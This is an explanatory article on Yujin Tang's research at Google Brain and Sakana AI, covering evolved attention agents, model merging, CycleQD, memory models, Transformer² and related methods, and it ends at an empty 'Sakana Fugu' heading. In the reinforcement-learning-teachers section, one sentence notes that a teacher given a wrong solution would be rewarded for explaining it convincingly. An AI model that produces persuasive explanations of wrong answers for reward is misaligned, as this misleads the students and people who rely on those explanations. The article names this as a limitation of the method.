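# Yujin Tang's work on self-adapting language models, and automated AI research at Sakana AI

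## Who Yujin Tang is, and his work at Google Brain up to 2023

Yujin Tang is a research scientist at Sakana AI, an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo. He works on ways to evolve, merge and adapt neural networks, and in 2026 he led the team behind Sakana Fugu, a model that directs other models. According to Tang, he earned his bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, his master's at Waseda University and his doctorate in computer science at the University of Tokyo. He then worked in Tokyo as a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, which later became part of Google DeepMind, before moving to Sakana.

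Sakana is also known for The AI Scientist, a system that does machine learning research and writes papers about it. Tang did not write the two main papers on the system, *The AI Scientist* (2024) and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the second of which is by Yutaro Yamada and seven co-authors. He appears only in their acknowledgements, among the people who gave feedback, so the papers' statements about risk are not his.

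### Weights, fine-tuning and evolution strategies

A neural network works by multiplying lists of numbers by tables of numbers called weight matrices, and training adjusts the entries in these matrices until the outputs are good. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model for a particular task. Plain fine-tuning can change every entry, which takes a lot of memory and produces a full-sized copy of the model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to save memory and storage. It freezes the trained matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, which together are called an adapter. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W.

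Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives an even smaller set of numbers to adjust. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of independent components, each of which takes one direction in the input to one direction in the output and multiplies it by a strength, the singular value. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two components:

- a "shared" component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and singular value 4, which responds only to what the two input numbers have in common;
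- a "difference" component with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and singular value 2, which responds only to the gap between them.

The matrix therefore turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Halving the singular value of the difference component, from 2 to 1, changes that component's rows to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The whole matrix then has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so all four entries have changed. The input (1, 1) still gives (4, 4), but (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Rescaling can strengthen or weaken an existing direction, but it cannot add a new one. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has only 1,000 singular values, and Tang later adapted language models by tuning these alone.

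Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which uses calculus to find the direction of change that would reduce the error. An evolution strategy instead tries many random variations of a set of numbers, keeps the best and repeats, so it needs only a score for each candidate. In 2020 and 2021 Tang used a common version called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial by one of the method's inventors, divides the method into sampling, selection, adaptation of the covariance matrix and control of the step size.

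In the notation of *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014), CMA-ES draws each round's candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The candidates form a cloud centred on m, the current best guess. The matrix C sets the cloud's shape and σ its overall width. The algorithm scores every candidate, moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones, and stretches the cloud along the directions in which they lay. It then widens the cloud if recent moves have kept pointing the same way, and shrinks it if they have cancelled out.

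C takes the most computing resources because it has a row and a column for every number being searched. It has about 13 million entries for 3,667 numbers, and about 22 trillion for 4.7 million. CMA-ES therefore suits small networks, and Tang's first task was to make a capable network small enough. Researchers are still developing the method, and *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) presents a framework for it.

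### The self-interpretable agent of 2020

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) started from inattentional blindness, people's tendency to miss things in plain sight while concentrating on something else. (Neuroevolution means training neural networks by evolutionary search.) They built a game-playing agent with a similar restriction on its input. Google Research's account of the work, *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes the restriction as a bottleneck that might help performance.

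The agent first shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-pixel window across it, 4 pixels at a time. This produces 529 overlapping patches, each a list of 147 numbers. Two small layers convert every patch into a "key" and a "query" of four numbers each. Self-attention, the operation at the heart of today's language models, then compares all the keys with all the queries to produce a 529 by 529 table in which every row sums to one. Tang and colleagues treat each row as one patch's vote, divided among all the patches, and rank the patches by their column totals. The controller, a recurrent network of 16 units that carries some memory from frame to frame, receives the row and column of each of the top ten patches, twenty numbers in all, and nothing about their colour or content.

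Gradient descent handles the abrupt cutoff of a top ten badly, so the team used CMA-ES. The agent had 3,667 learnable numbers, 2,483 of them in the controller. Each round tested 256 candidates, and in the driving game each candidate's score was its average over 16 drives. Tang and colleagues wrote that existing methods needed at least 1,000 times as many parameters. This is true of the "world model" agents they compared against, which learn to compress and predict the screen and had 4,733,485 parameters. An agent using PPO, a popular gradient-based method, had 445,955, about 122 times as many as Tang's agent, though it did not solve the driving task.

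That task, CarRacing, rewards a car for each tile of track it covers and counts as solved at an average above 900 over 100 drives. In the other, DoomTakeCover, which comes from the shooting game *Doom*, the player can only step sideways or stand still as monsters launch fireballs. It earns a point for each time step it survives, and the threshold is 750. Tang's agent averaged 914 in CarRacing and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, compared with 906 and 1,092 for the earlier world model agent. The 33-point gap in the *Doom* task means little, because the standard deviations there were above 550. The main result was that Tang's agent matched the world model agent at a tiny fraction of its size.

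Tang and colleagues then changed the scenery and reran the agents without retraining them. The genetic algorithm in the table is another evolutionary method, which trained an agent with the same architecture as the world model.

| Test | Attention agent | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Altered colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
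| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob near the car | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| New floor texture | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
| Text on the screen | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

The advantage over the world model is large under every change. The advantage over the other two methods is large for the colours and bars but not for the blob, which hardly affected their performance either. Tang and colleagues also conceded that the changes favoured attention-based methods, because no change altered the objects that mattered to the task.

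The agent failed when the changes were harsher. When the team drew a fake lane beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with YouTube videos, the car stopped while the selected patches settled on a cat. The score fell to −58 when the background was random noise. An agent trained from scratch in the noise reached 577, but its ten patches always lay on the noise rather than the road.

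The agent is "self-interpretable" by construction. Its controller receives only ten positions from the screen, so marking those patches on the frame gives a complete record of its visual input at that moment, whereas a heat map computed afterwards for an ordinary network is only an estimate. The record shows where to look for an explanation of how the controller uses the positions, but a person still has to supply that explanation and test it. In *Doom*, the selected patches often included the portrait at the bottom of the screen, and Tang and colleagues could only suspect that the controller used it as a fixed point for judging distance to the fireballs. The patches can also be misleading. With the agent trained in noise, an observer might conclude from the patches alone that the road played no part in its driving, when it had apparently learned to steer by avoiding the noise.

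### An agent that tolerates shuffled inputs

The 2020 agent still relied on every pixel arriving in its usual place. Tang and Ha (2021) removed that assumption in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*. They noted that people can learn to "see" through electrodes on the tongue or ride a bicycle with reversed steering, but that this takes months. They wanted an agent that could adapt immediately if someone rewired its sensors.

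They wanted the agent to be permutation invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when its inputs are reordered. To achieve this, they added a layer in front of the agent's usual network. In this layer, each input, which may be one sensor reading or one 6 by 6 patch of screen, goes into its own copy of a small network. The copies share the same weights, and each receives only its own input and the agent's previous action. Each copy outputs a message, and attention combines the messages into one fixed-size summary. The summary is in effect a weighted sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the messages. The number of messages can also vary, so the agent accepts more or fewer inputs than it had in training.

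A copy isn't told which sensor it serves, so it uses the agent's previous action to work this out. The joint angles of a walking robot's legs all vary over similar ranges in similar ways, but each responds differently to the agent's own movements. Identification takes a few steps and lowers performance somewhat. On a cart-pole task, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, the agent averaged 472, compared with 593 for an ordinary network. With the five inputs shuffled, the agent still averaged 471, while the ordinary network fell to 38. With five channels of pure noise added, the agent scored 461, although Tang and Ha had to halve the layer's output by hand to allow for the extra inputs.

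They also reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during a run, on this task and three others: a simulated four-legged walker called Ant, the Atari game *Pong*, and CarRacing.

| Interval between shuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| No reshuffling | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

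Repeated shuffling barely affected the walker and the car. In *Pong*, where 21 is a perfect score, shuffling every 500 steps did little harm, but shuffling every 25 steps made the agent lose almost every point. So the claim that the agent can work through several shuffles holds, but some tasks need a long interval between shuffles.

The *Pong* agent learned by imitating an existing player, and Tang and Ha hid part of the screen during some of this training. An agent trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely won with them missing, but it did fairly well when it received the whole screen. For CarRacing, they placed the new layer in front of the 2020 agent and replaced the grass with each of four pictures. The old agent scored below zero on all four, while the new one scored 646, 503, 661 and 171, against 801 on the normal track. The 2020 agent combined with a technique called NetRand beat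 the new agent on one picture (709 against 503) but did far worse on another (−51 against 646), so shuffling was not the only way to make the agent more robust.

The invariance covers only the agent's inputs. Rewiring the robot's motors would still defeat the agent, because it would need feedback from the environment to learn what each action did. The method also did not work with single-pixel patches. Tang and Ha expected no direct harm from experiments of this size, but they noted that a system able to take in data from millions of sensors could be used for surveillance as well as weather forecasting. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) is a later attempt to make such agents train faster.

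### EvoJAX and the survey of collective intelligence

Training the shuffled CarRacing agent was slow, taking about ten days on 256 processors. Most researchers using evolutionary methods ran their candidates as separate processes on clusters of ordinary processors, each with its own copy of the network and the game, while the rest of deep learning had moved to graphics chips. *EvoJAX* (Tang, Tian and Ha, 2022) introduced a toolkit that runs the search algorithm, the network and the task together on an accelerator, such as a graphics chip. It keeps one copy of the network's program and feeds in the whole population's weights as a batch. Training on a hard version of the cart-pole task fell from 37 minutes to 2. The gain depends on rewriting the task so that many copies run in parallel, and tasks that are hard to rewrite this way benefit little. Later tools used the same approach, including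 *TensorNEAT* (2025), a graphics-chip library that cites EvoJAX.

*Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, a survey by Ha and Tang (2021, revised March 2022), explains the reasoning behind the two agents most clearly. They argue that engineers build neural networks the way they build bridges, to a fixed design that stands regardless of the weather. Army ants form bridges out of their own bodies, which adjust as conditions change. Systems of many simple parts that interact locally tend to be adaptable in this way, and Ha and Tang want deep learning to borrow from them.

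Ha and Tang also suggest that the rigid style may be an accident of history. In the 1990s and early 2000s there was a large literature on cellular neural networks, analog circuits in which each cell interacts only with its neighbours, but it almost disappeared after 2006. They attribute this more to accessibility than to any failure of the idea. Training such a circuit meant solving at least nine differential equations, whereas anyone with basic programming skills could soon train an ordinary network on a graphics chip. This explanation is plausible but conjectural, and they admit that nobody can pinpoint the reason.

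Their positive evidence comes from image processing, reinforcement learning, large populations of agents, and meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. In one striking line of work, every pixel is a tiny network that communicates only with its neighbours, and the image regrows after damage. But Ha and Tang acknowledge that the image work had succeeded only on small, simple datasets, and that no one had yet moved the modular controllers to physical robots. The meta-learning results, which they thought might change how people use neural networks, also came from small experiments. The learned rules improved faster than gradient descent at first but peaked early, and gradient descent reached a better final result.

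## 2024: evolving and merging language models

At Sakana, Tang moved from small game-playing agents to language models with billions of weights. CMA-ES cannot search that many weights directly, so in three 2024 papers, Tang and his colleagues started from trained models and searched for good ways to combine them or manage their memory.

### Evolutionary model merging

Model merging builds a new model from the weights or layers of existing ones. It needs no further training, so it was already popular with hobbyists, and merged models had come to dominate the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. But people mostly guessed which models to combine and in what proportions. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) used evolutionary search to choose the proportions. Tang is the third of the paper's five authors, and *Nature Machine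 Intelligence* published the work in 2025.

One way to merge models is to mix their weights. This requires parents that are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from a parent's gives a "task vector", the list of changes that fine-tuning made. The method deletes a random share of each parent's changes, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then resolves cases where some parents raised a weight and others lowered it. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, and the three parents changed it by +0.06, +0.02 and −0.03. The positive changes outweigh the negative one, so the method drops the negative change and averages the other two, which gives 0.54 if the parents count equally.

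CMA-ES varies two numbers for each parent, the share of its changes to keep and how much weight to give them. The method allows separate settings for every layer, but Akiba and colleagues saw no notable improvement from more complicated settings, which they attributed to limited data. Their main merged model therefore used one pair of numbers per parent across all layers, six numbers in total.

The other method, which Tang directed, leaves every weight unchanged and chooses the path that data takes through the parents' layers. Data might pass through most of model A, jump to a layer of model B and then return. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, there are about 10<sup>109</sup> possible paths. To reduce this number, the team listed all 64 layers in order three times and let the search switch each of the 192 slots on or off. After a jump, a layer may receive numbers on a different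 scale from those it was trained on, so CMA-ES also adjusts a scaling factor for each jump. Removing these factors from the evolved model reduced its performance by more than 20 percent.

#### The Japanese mathematics experiment

The team wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The parent models were one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They used CMA-ES to maximise accuracy on 1,069 school-level problems translated into Japanese, then ran the final test on 250 other problems from the MGSM benchmark. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The last column below is the average score on nine tests of general Japanese ability.

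| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B (Japanese parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B (maths parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B (maths parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged by mixing weights, 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged by choosing a path, 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Merged both ways, 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Swallow 70B (Japanese) | 13.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | – |
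| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

Most of the improvement came from mixing weights. With the path search added, the merged model solved only eight more of the 250 problems, and its general Japanese ability declined. The team also tried every ordering of the models in the path search and reported the best result, which may have inflated those scores a little.

The search mattered. The same mixing method with standard settings scored 35.2, and the best of six models fine-tuned on the same 1,069 problems scored 43.2. But some of the improvement came from answering in the right language. WizardMath scores 83.2 on the English version of such problems, so it could already do the mathematics. Akiba and colleagues found that some of a larger merged model's gains were on problems its mathematics parent had reasoned through correctly but in English. On others, the parent had misunderstood the Japanese question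 or reasoned incorrectly.

The choice of parent models also matters, though less than one might expect. In a slightly modified version of the experiment, adding eight irrelevant models, including a German and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0 to 40.8.

The team then merged the Japanese model with the language part of LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. The team scored answers by their overlap with a reference answer. On 500 general questions in Japanese, mixing weights raised the score from LLaVA's 14.3 to 19.7. On 50 questions about Japanese culture and objects, which the team wrote with help from GPT-4V, the score rose from 41.1 to 51.2. An unoptimised merge scored 46.5 on the second test, so about half of that gain came from merging alone.

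#### Limits and later methods

Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that merged models inherit their parents' limitations and that some answers lacked logical coherence. The study did not include instruction fine-tuning or alignment, so the models may produce factually flawed output. In a separate statement on ethical and societal impact, the researchers name lower cost and wider access as benefits, but warn that combining diverse models could cause unexpected behaviours or biases and make the resulting models harder to interpret. They describe their models as mainly a proof of concept, which may need further verification before critical or wide public use.

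Merging also requires the parents' weights, though not their training data, which developers often keep private. This rules out models offered only as an online service, such as GPT-4. WizardMath's licence barred commercial use, so the team released the merged model on the same terms. They made a second version from freely licensed parents, and it scored 52.4 on the mathematics test.

CMA-ES proposes new mixtures by random sampling. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small neural networks to propose them. It records every mixture tried, labels the top 30% as winners, and learns to turn losing mixtures into ones that resemble winners. The best merged models then become the parents for another round.

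Jiang and colleagues compare EvoGM with a CMA-ES baseline that they credit to Akiba's team. On eight language tasks for which the parents had been fine-tuned, EvoGM averaged 82.4 and CMA-ES 79.4. On eight unfamiliar tasks, with a separate mixture for each, EvoGM averaged 41.9% on the tests and CMA-ES 38.4%. With one mixture for all eight, EvoGM averaged 35.5% and CMA-ES 34.9%. A baseline that used the best unmerged parent beat both, at 37.3%. Learned proposals therefore seem to help most when the merged model is built for a single task. The comparison covers the mixing of weights but not the search for paths. EvoGM also needs parents with a common base model, and Jiang and colleagues warn in their impact statement that merged models may inherit biases, privacy concerns or unsafe behaviour.

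### CycleQD: keeping many good models

A single score works well for one skill, but with several skills, developers have to decide how much each should count, or how much training data of each kind to use. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024), Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues avoided this choice by using quality-diversity, a kind of evolutionary search that keeps many good solutions of different kinds. Tang proposed the algorithm and managed the project, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

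The three skills were writing code, operating a computer through text commands, and querying databases. The team fine-tuned one expert for each skill from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. CycleQD stores models in grids, one for each skill. In the coding grid, a model's row depends on its database score and its column on its operating-system score, and each cell keeps only the best coder. A mediocre coder that is unusually good with databases can therefore stay in the grid and become a parent later. The other two grids work the same way, with a different skill as the measure of quality.

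The search takes the grids in turn, and each round has four steps:

1. Pick two parents from the current grid, favouring models that do well on all three skills.
2. Merge them by averaging their task vectors in random proportions, which in practice stay close to half and half.
3. Mutate the result by rescaling the SVD components of each matrix of changes by random factors.
4. Test the new model on all three skills, and place it in every grid where it beats the current occupant of its cell.

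Mutation is necessary because repeated averaging can only produce blends of the original three experts. Rescaling the components takes the search beyond those blends but keeps it to directions that proved useful in fine-tuning. After 1,200 rounds, the team merged the best model from each grid into a single model.

| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
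| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all three | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Experts merged with CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Experts merged with NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0 | 41.6 | 38.5 | 53.7 |

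CycleQD beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three skills, by 5.4 points on average. Kuroki and colleagues describe it as on par with GPT-3.5-Turbo. That is fair for the average, but CycleQD scored 5.6 points lower on coding. It leads NSGA-II, an older evolutionary method that optimizes for several goals at once, by only 0.8 points, and the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs. To save computing time, the team also removed operating-system problems that none of the experts or GPT models could solve, so the operating-system scores are higher than they would be on the full set.

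The method took about 410 GPU hours, not counting the time to train the experts, compared with 200 for fine-tuning on all three skills. Most of the extra time went to testing models. But the search produces a collection of models rather than one.

The team also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With no mutation, the average was 49.4. Adding random noise to the weights lowered it to 48.5, while SVD mutation raised it to 51.7. Noise may be less harmful in other settings. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) also breed models by merging, but they apply random noise to small LoRA adapters and report that each of their operations helped. Their method adapts a population of models to a new task with only 200 examples.

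CycleQD's stated limitation is that the experts must be compatible. When the team merged pairs of image models that outline objects, the merged models kept 62% to 97% of the experts' performance, and pairs of similar models generally merged better. The language model kept most of its general abilities but lost 12% of its score on school mathematics. The paper has no ethics statement.

### Neural Attention Memory Models

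A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a key and a value for each token in every layer so it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Earlier methods saved memory by dropping tokens according to hand-written rules, but this usually reduced performance somewhat. In *An Evolved Universal Transformer Memory*, Cetin, Sun and colleagues (2024) evolved a small network, called a Neural Attention Memory Model (NAMM), to decide which tokens to drop. Tang coordinated the project, and the paper also appeared at ICLR in 2025.

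A NAMM takes as input the attention that each stored token has received from later tokens. It converts this record into frequencies, as audio software does with sound, and compresses them with a moving average that gives recent attention more weight. The network then compares each token with the ones that came after it, so it can drop the older copy of a repeated phrase and keep the newer one. It scores each token, and the language model deletes those with negative scores. Every layer uses the same network, which has about 4,000 learnable parameters.

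Evolution suits this task because the final decision is either keep or drop. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every decision the same and occasionally flips one, which makes gradient descent hard to use, as with the top-ten cutoff in Tang's 2020 agent. The team used CMA-ES to train the NAMM on Llama 3 8B with three long-text tasks, added one at a time. The memory savings are a by-product, because the score measured only performance relative to the same model with its full memory.

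The table compares the NAMM to full memory and to H2O, one of the hand-written methods. The first three rows use Llama 3 8B. In the last three, the team attached the same NAMM to other models without retraining it.

| Test | Full memory | H2O | NAMM | Memory kept by NAMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench (long texts) | 28.86 | 28.37 | 29.33 | 83% |
| InfiniteBench (very long texts) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 11.00 | 40% |
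| ChouBun (Japanese) | 21.21 | 19.86 | 24.44 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B on LongBench | 35.22 | 34.17 | 34.70 | 83% |
| Video questions | 43.84 | 41.97 | 44.38 | 72% |
| Simulated robot control | 29.04 | 28.70 | 31.73 | 81% |

Cetin and colleagues report an 11% improvement on LongBench, or 7% on the tasks not used in training. These figures average the relative change on each task, so large relative gains on tasks with very low scores raise the average a lot. The plain average score rose by less than 2%. Their summary table lists LongBench memory as 25% of the full size, where the full size is the 32,768-token maximum. Compared with what the model stored on average, the saving was 17%. H2O kept less memory than the NAMM in every row, so its lower scores are partly due to heavier pruning.

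The InfiniteBench gain is large, but the model started near zero and still lagged far behind models designed for very long texts. The transfer results are more surprising, since the NAMM had been trained only on text. With video, it dropped mostly redundant frames and kept the words of the question. It can move between models because it takes attention values as input, which all these models produce. However, the larger Llama model performed slightly worse with it.

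An appendix covers limitations, and the main text has no ethics statement. Training a NAMM requires the exact attention values, so it can't use the fast software that avoids storing them. The design also fails on a test that hides one important fact near the start of a long, unrelated text. For texts of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the score fell from 7.53 with full memory to 4.80. The fact receives attention only at the beginning, and the moving average gradually erases the record. Making the average fade more slowly, without retraining, raised the score to 5.33.

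## 2025 and 2026: models that adapt themselves or direct other models

Once the search had ended, the merged models of 2024 used the same weights for every question. In January 2025, Tang and two colleagues at Sakana published a way to adjust a model's weights for each task as it arrives. By June 2026 he was leading a team that released a model for choosing and instructing other companies' models.

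### Transformer²

Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025), in *Transformer-Squared*, assume that a large model already has most of the abilities a new task calls for, so fine-tuning should bring them out rather than add to them. Their method is singular value fine-tuning, or SVF. It writes each weight matrix in its SVD form, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values. SVF freezes U and V and learns a list z with one multiplier for each singular value:

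W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ, where Σ′ = Σ · diag(z)

For an input x, component i used to add σᵢuᵢ(vᵢᵀx) to the output and now adds zᵢ times that. Setting z to (1, 0.5), for example, halves the "difference" component of the two-by-two matrix described earlier. An m by n matrix has only min(m, n) multipliers, far fewer numbers than a LoRA adapter uses. The multipliers for all the matrices together make up one expert vector.

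Sun and colleagues trained one expert vector per task by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question x, and its answer ŷ earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training adjusts z by gradient ascent, the uphill counterpart of gradient descent, to increase

J(z) = E[r · log π′(ŷ | x)] − λ · KL(π′ ‖ π)

where π is the original model and π′ the adjusted one. The first term makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less so. The second is a penalty that grows as the adjusted model's behaviour moves away from the original's, and λ sets its strength. This kind of training needs only a way to check the final answer, not a worked solution. It has trouble when the base model is so weak that it almost never earns a positive reward.

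#### Results on the training tasks

For each of three base models, the team trained separate experts for school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (MBPP-Pro) and easy science questions (ARC-Easy). It trained the LoRA adapters to predict the text of official solutions.

| Base model | Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unchanged | 75.9 | 64.7 | 88.6 |
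| | LoRA | 77.2 | 67.7 | 89.0 |
| | SVF | 79.2 | 66.7 | 89.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Unchanged | 42.8 | 49.5 | 81.7 |
| | LoRA | 44.7 | 51.5 | 81.2 |
| | SVF | 49.7 | 51.5 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Unchanged | 85.3 | 80.8 | 89.1 |
| | LoRA | 77.3 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| | SVF | 88.3 | 80.8 | 88.5 |

SVF beat LoRA in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost two, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" LoRA is slightly overstated. LoRA also made the 70B model much worse at mathematics and programming. Sun and colleagues blame the small datasets and the lack of detailed reasoning in the official solutions, so some of the gap comes from the training data rather than from LoRA.

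A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, the team varied which of these they changed and how they trained them, to separate the effects of the two choices.

| Method | Training | Layers changed | Learnable numbers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVF | Reinforcement | Both | 0.58 million | 79.2 |
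| SVF | Reinforcement | Attention | 0.16 million | 76.2 |
| SVF | Predicting solutions | Attention | 0.16 million | 60.5 |
| LoRA | Reinforcement | Attention | 6.82 million | 57.9 |
| LoRA | Predicting solutions | Attention | 6.82 million | 77.2 |
| LoRA | Predicting solutions | Both | 35.13 million | 75.7 |

The best SVF expert had less than a tenth as many learnable parameters as the smaller LoRA adapter. But SVF did well only when trained with reinforcement learning, and LoRA only when trained on solution text. When both methods changed only the attention layers, LoRA scored a point higher. The experiment therefore favours SVF with reinforcement learning over LoRA with solution text, but it doesn't show that rescaling singular values is better in general.

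#### Choosing a vector for a new task

Transformer² is the full system, named after its two passes through the model. In the first pass it works out which expert vector suits the task, and in the second it answers with the adjusted weights. Sun and colleagues tried three ways to make the choice:

1. **Prompt.** The model reads the question and names its category: mathematics, code, reasoning or "others". The system then loads the matching expert, or leaves the weights alone for "others".
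2. **Classifier.** This works the same way, except that the model first loads an extra SVF vector trained to sort questions into categories.
3. **Few-shot.** The system blends the experts into a new vector, z′ = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃. It finds the proportions with the cross-entropy method, a simple relative of CMA-ES. Each candidate's score is its performance on ten example problems from the new task, so someone has to supply those problems with their answers.

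The test tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), another set of Python problems (HumanEval) and harder science questions (ARC-Challenge). No expert had been trained on any of them. For LoRA, the team tested adapters from all the training tasks and reported the best score on each test.

| Base model | Method | MATH | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unchanged | 24.5 | 61.0 | 80.6 |
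| | Best LoRA | 24.1 | 52.4 | 81.1 |
| | Prompt | 25.2 | 61.6 | 81.7 |
| | Classifier | 25.2 | 62.8 | 81.4 |
| | Few-shot | 25.5 | 63.0 | 82.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Unchanged | 13.0 | 43.3 | 71.8 |
| | Best LoRA | 13.2 | 37.8 | 75.8 |
| | Prompt | 11.9 | 43.9 | 72.4 |
| | Classifier | 11.6 | 43.9 | 74.8 |
| | Few-shot | 13.4 | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Unchanged | 40.6 | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| | Best LoRA | 25.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
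| | Prompt | 40.4 | 79.9 | 88.5 |

Most of these gains are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the prompt method's gain for each of the two smaller models was just one more problem solved. The few-shot method gained more, 0.4 to 4.1 points, but its scores are somewhat inflated because the team ran several versions of the search and reported the best test result, with no validation set for choosing between them. The clearest finding is that Transformer² avoided the damage that LoRA did to performance in programming and, in the largest model, in mathematics.

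The few-shot method did best. The classifier sorted questions more accurately than the prompt but scored below it on three of the six tests where both ran, although Sun and colleagues describe a steady improvement from the prompt to the classifier to the few-shot method. The expert with the matching label may not be the most useful one. On MATH, the few-shot search gave the school-mathematics expert the smallest share of the three experts in both models, perhaps because competition problems depend more on logical reasoning.

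The first pass takes little time compared with the second when the answers are long, because the model only has to name a category. With the prompt method, it took 13% as long as the second pass on MATH and 19% on HumanEval, but 47% on ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single choice. The few-shot search takes longer but runs only once per task. A reduced version with three examples and ten rounds finished ARC-Challenge in about 11 minutes and scored 82.1.

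#### Moving vectors between models

The team also applied Llama's expert vectors to Mistral without retraining them. SVD lists singular values from largest to smallest, so the first multiplier applies to the strongest component in either model. Mistral's score rose from 43.3 to 45.1 on HumanEval and from 71.8 to 72.0 on ARC-Challenge, but fell from 13.0 to 12.0 on MATH. Shuffling the multipliers lowered all three scores, so their order carries some information from one model to the other. But the benefit is slight. On the three tasks the vectors had been trained for, they helped Mistral on only one, by 0.1 points. A few-shot blend of both models' vectors scored 46.8 on HumanEval and 75.6 on ARC-Challenge, but its 12.7 on MATH was still below the unchanged model's score. Sun and colleagues caution that the transfer may depend on the two models having similar architectures.

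#### What "self-adaptive" means

Sun and colleagues define self-adaptive models as ones that evaluate and modify their own behaviour in response to changes, "without external intervention". Transformer² does this in a narrow sense, by selecting or blending vectors that people trained beforehand for tasks they chose. The original weights and stored vectors stay the same, so the system learns nothing lasting from the questions it answers. It doesn't set its own goals, and it can't gain an ability that the base model lacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and suggest easing it with model merging.

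### Text-to-LoRA and Reinforcement Learning Teachers

Transformer² needs a stock of experts, and in *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, including Tang (2025), tried to produce experts on demand. They trained a network that takes a written description of a task and outputs a complete LoRA adapter for it in a single step. After training on nine existing adapters, the network could generate versions that matched the originals on the corresponding tests. On unfamiliar tasks, its adapters improved the base model but performed worse than adapters trained on data from those tasks.

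In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), Cetin, Zhao and Tang trained one model to write explanations for teaching another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Their teacher model avoids this because it receives both the question and the solution, and only has to write an explanation that connects them. Its reward depends on how probable the solution becomes to a student model that has read the explanation. Students trained on explanations from a teacher with 7 billion weights did better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science than students trained by established methods that used the reasoning of far larger models. The method needs problems with known solutions and assumes those solutions are correct. In principle, a teacher given a wrong solution would be rewarded for explaining it convincingly.

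### Sakana Fugu

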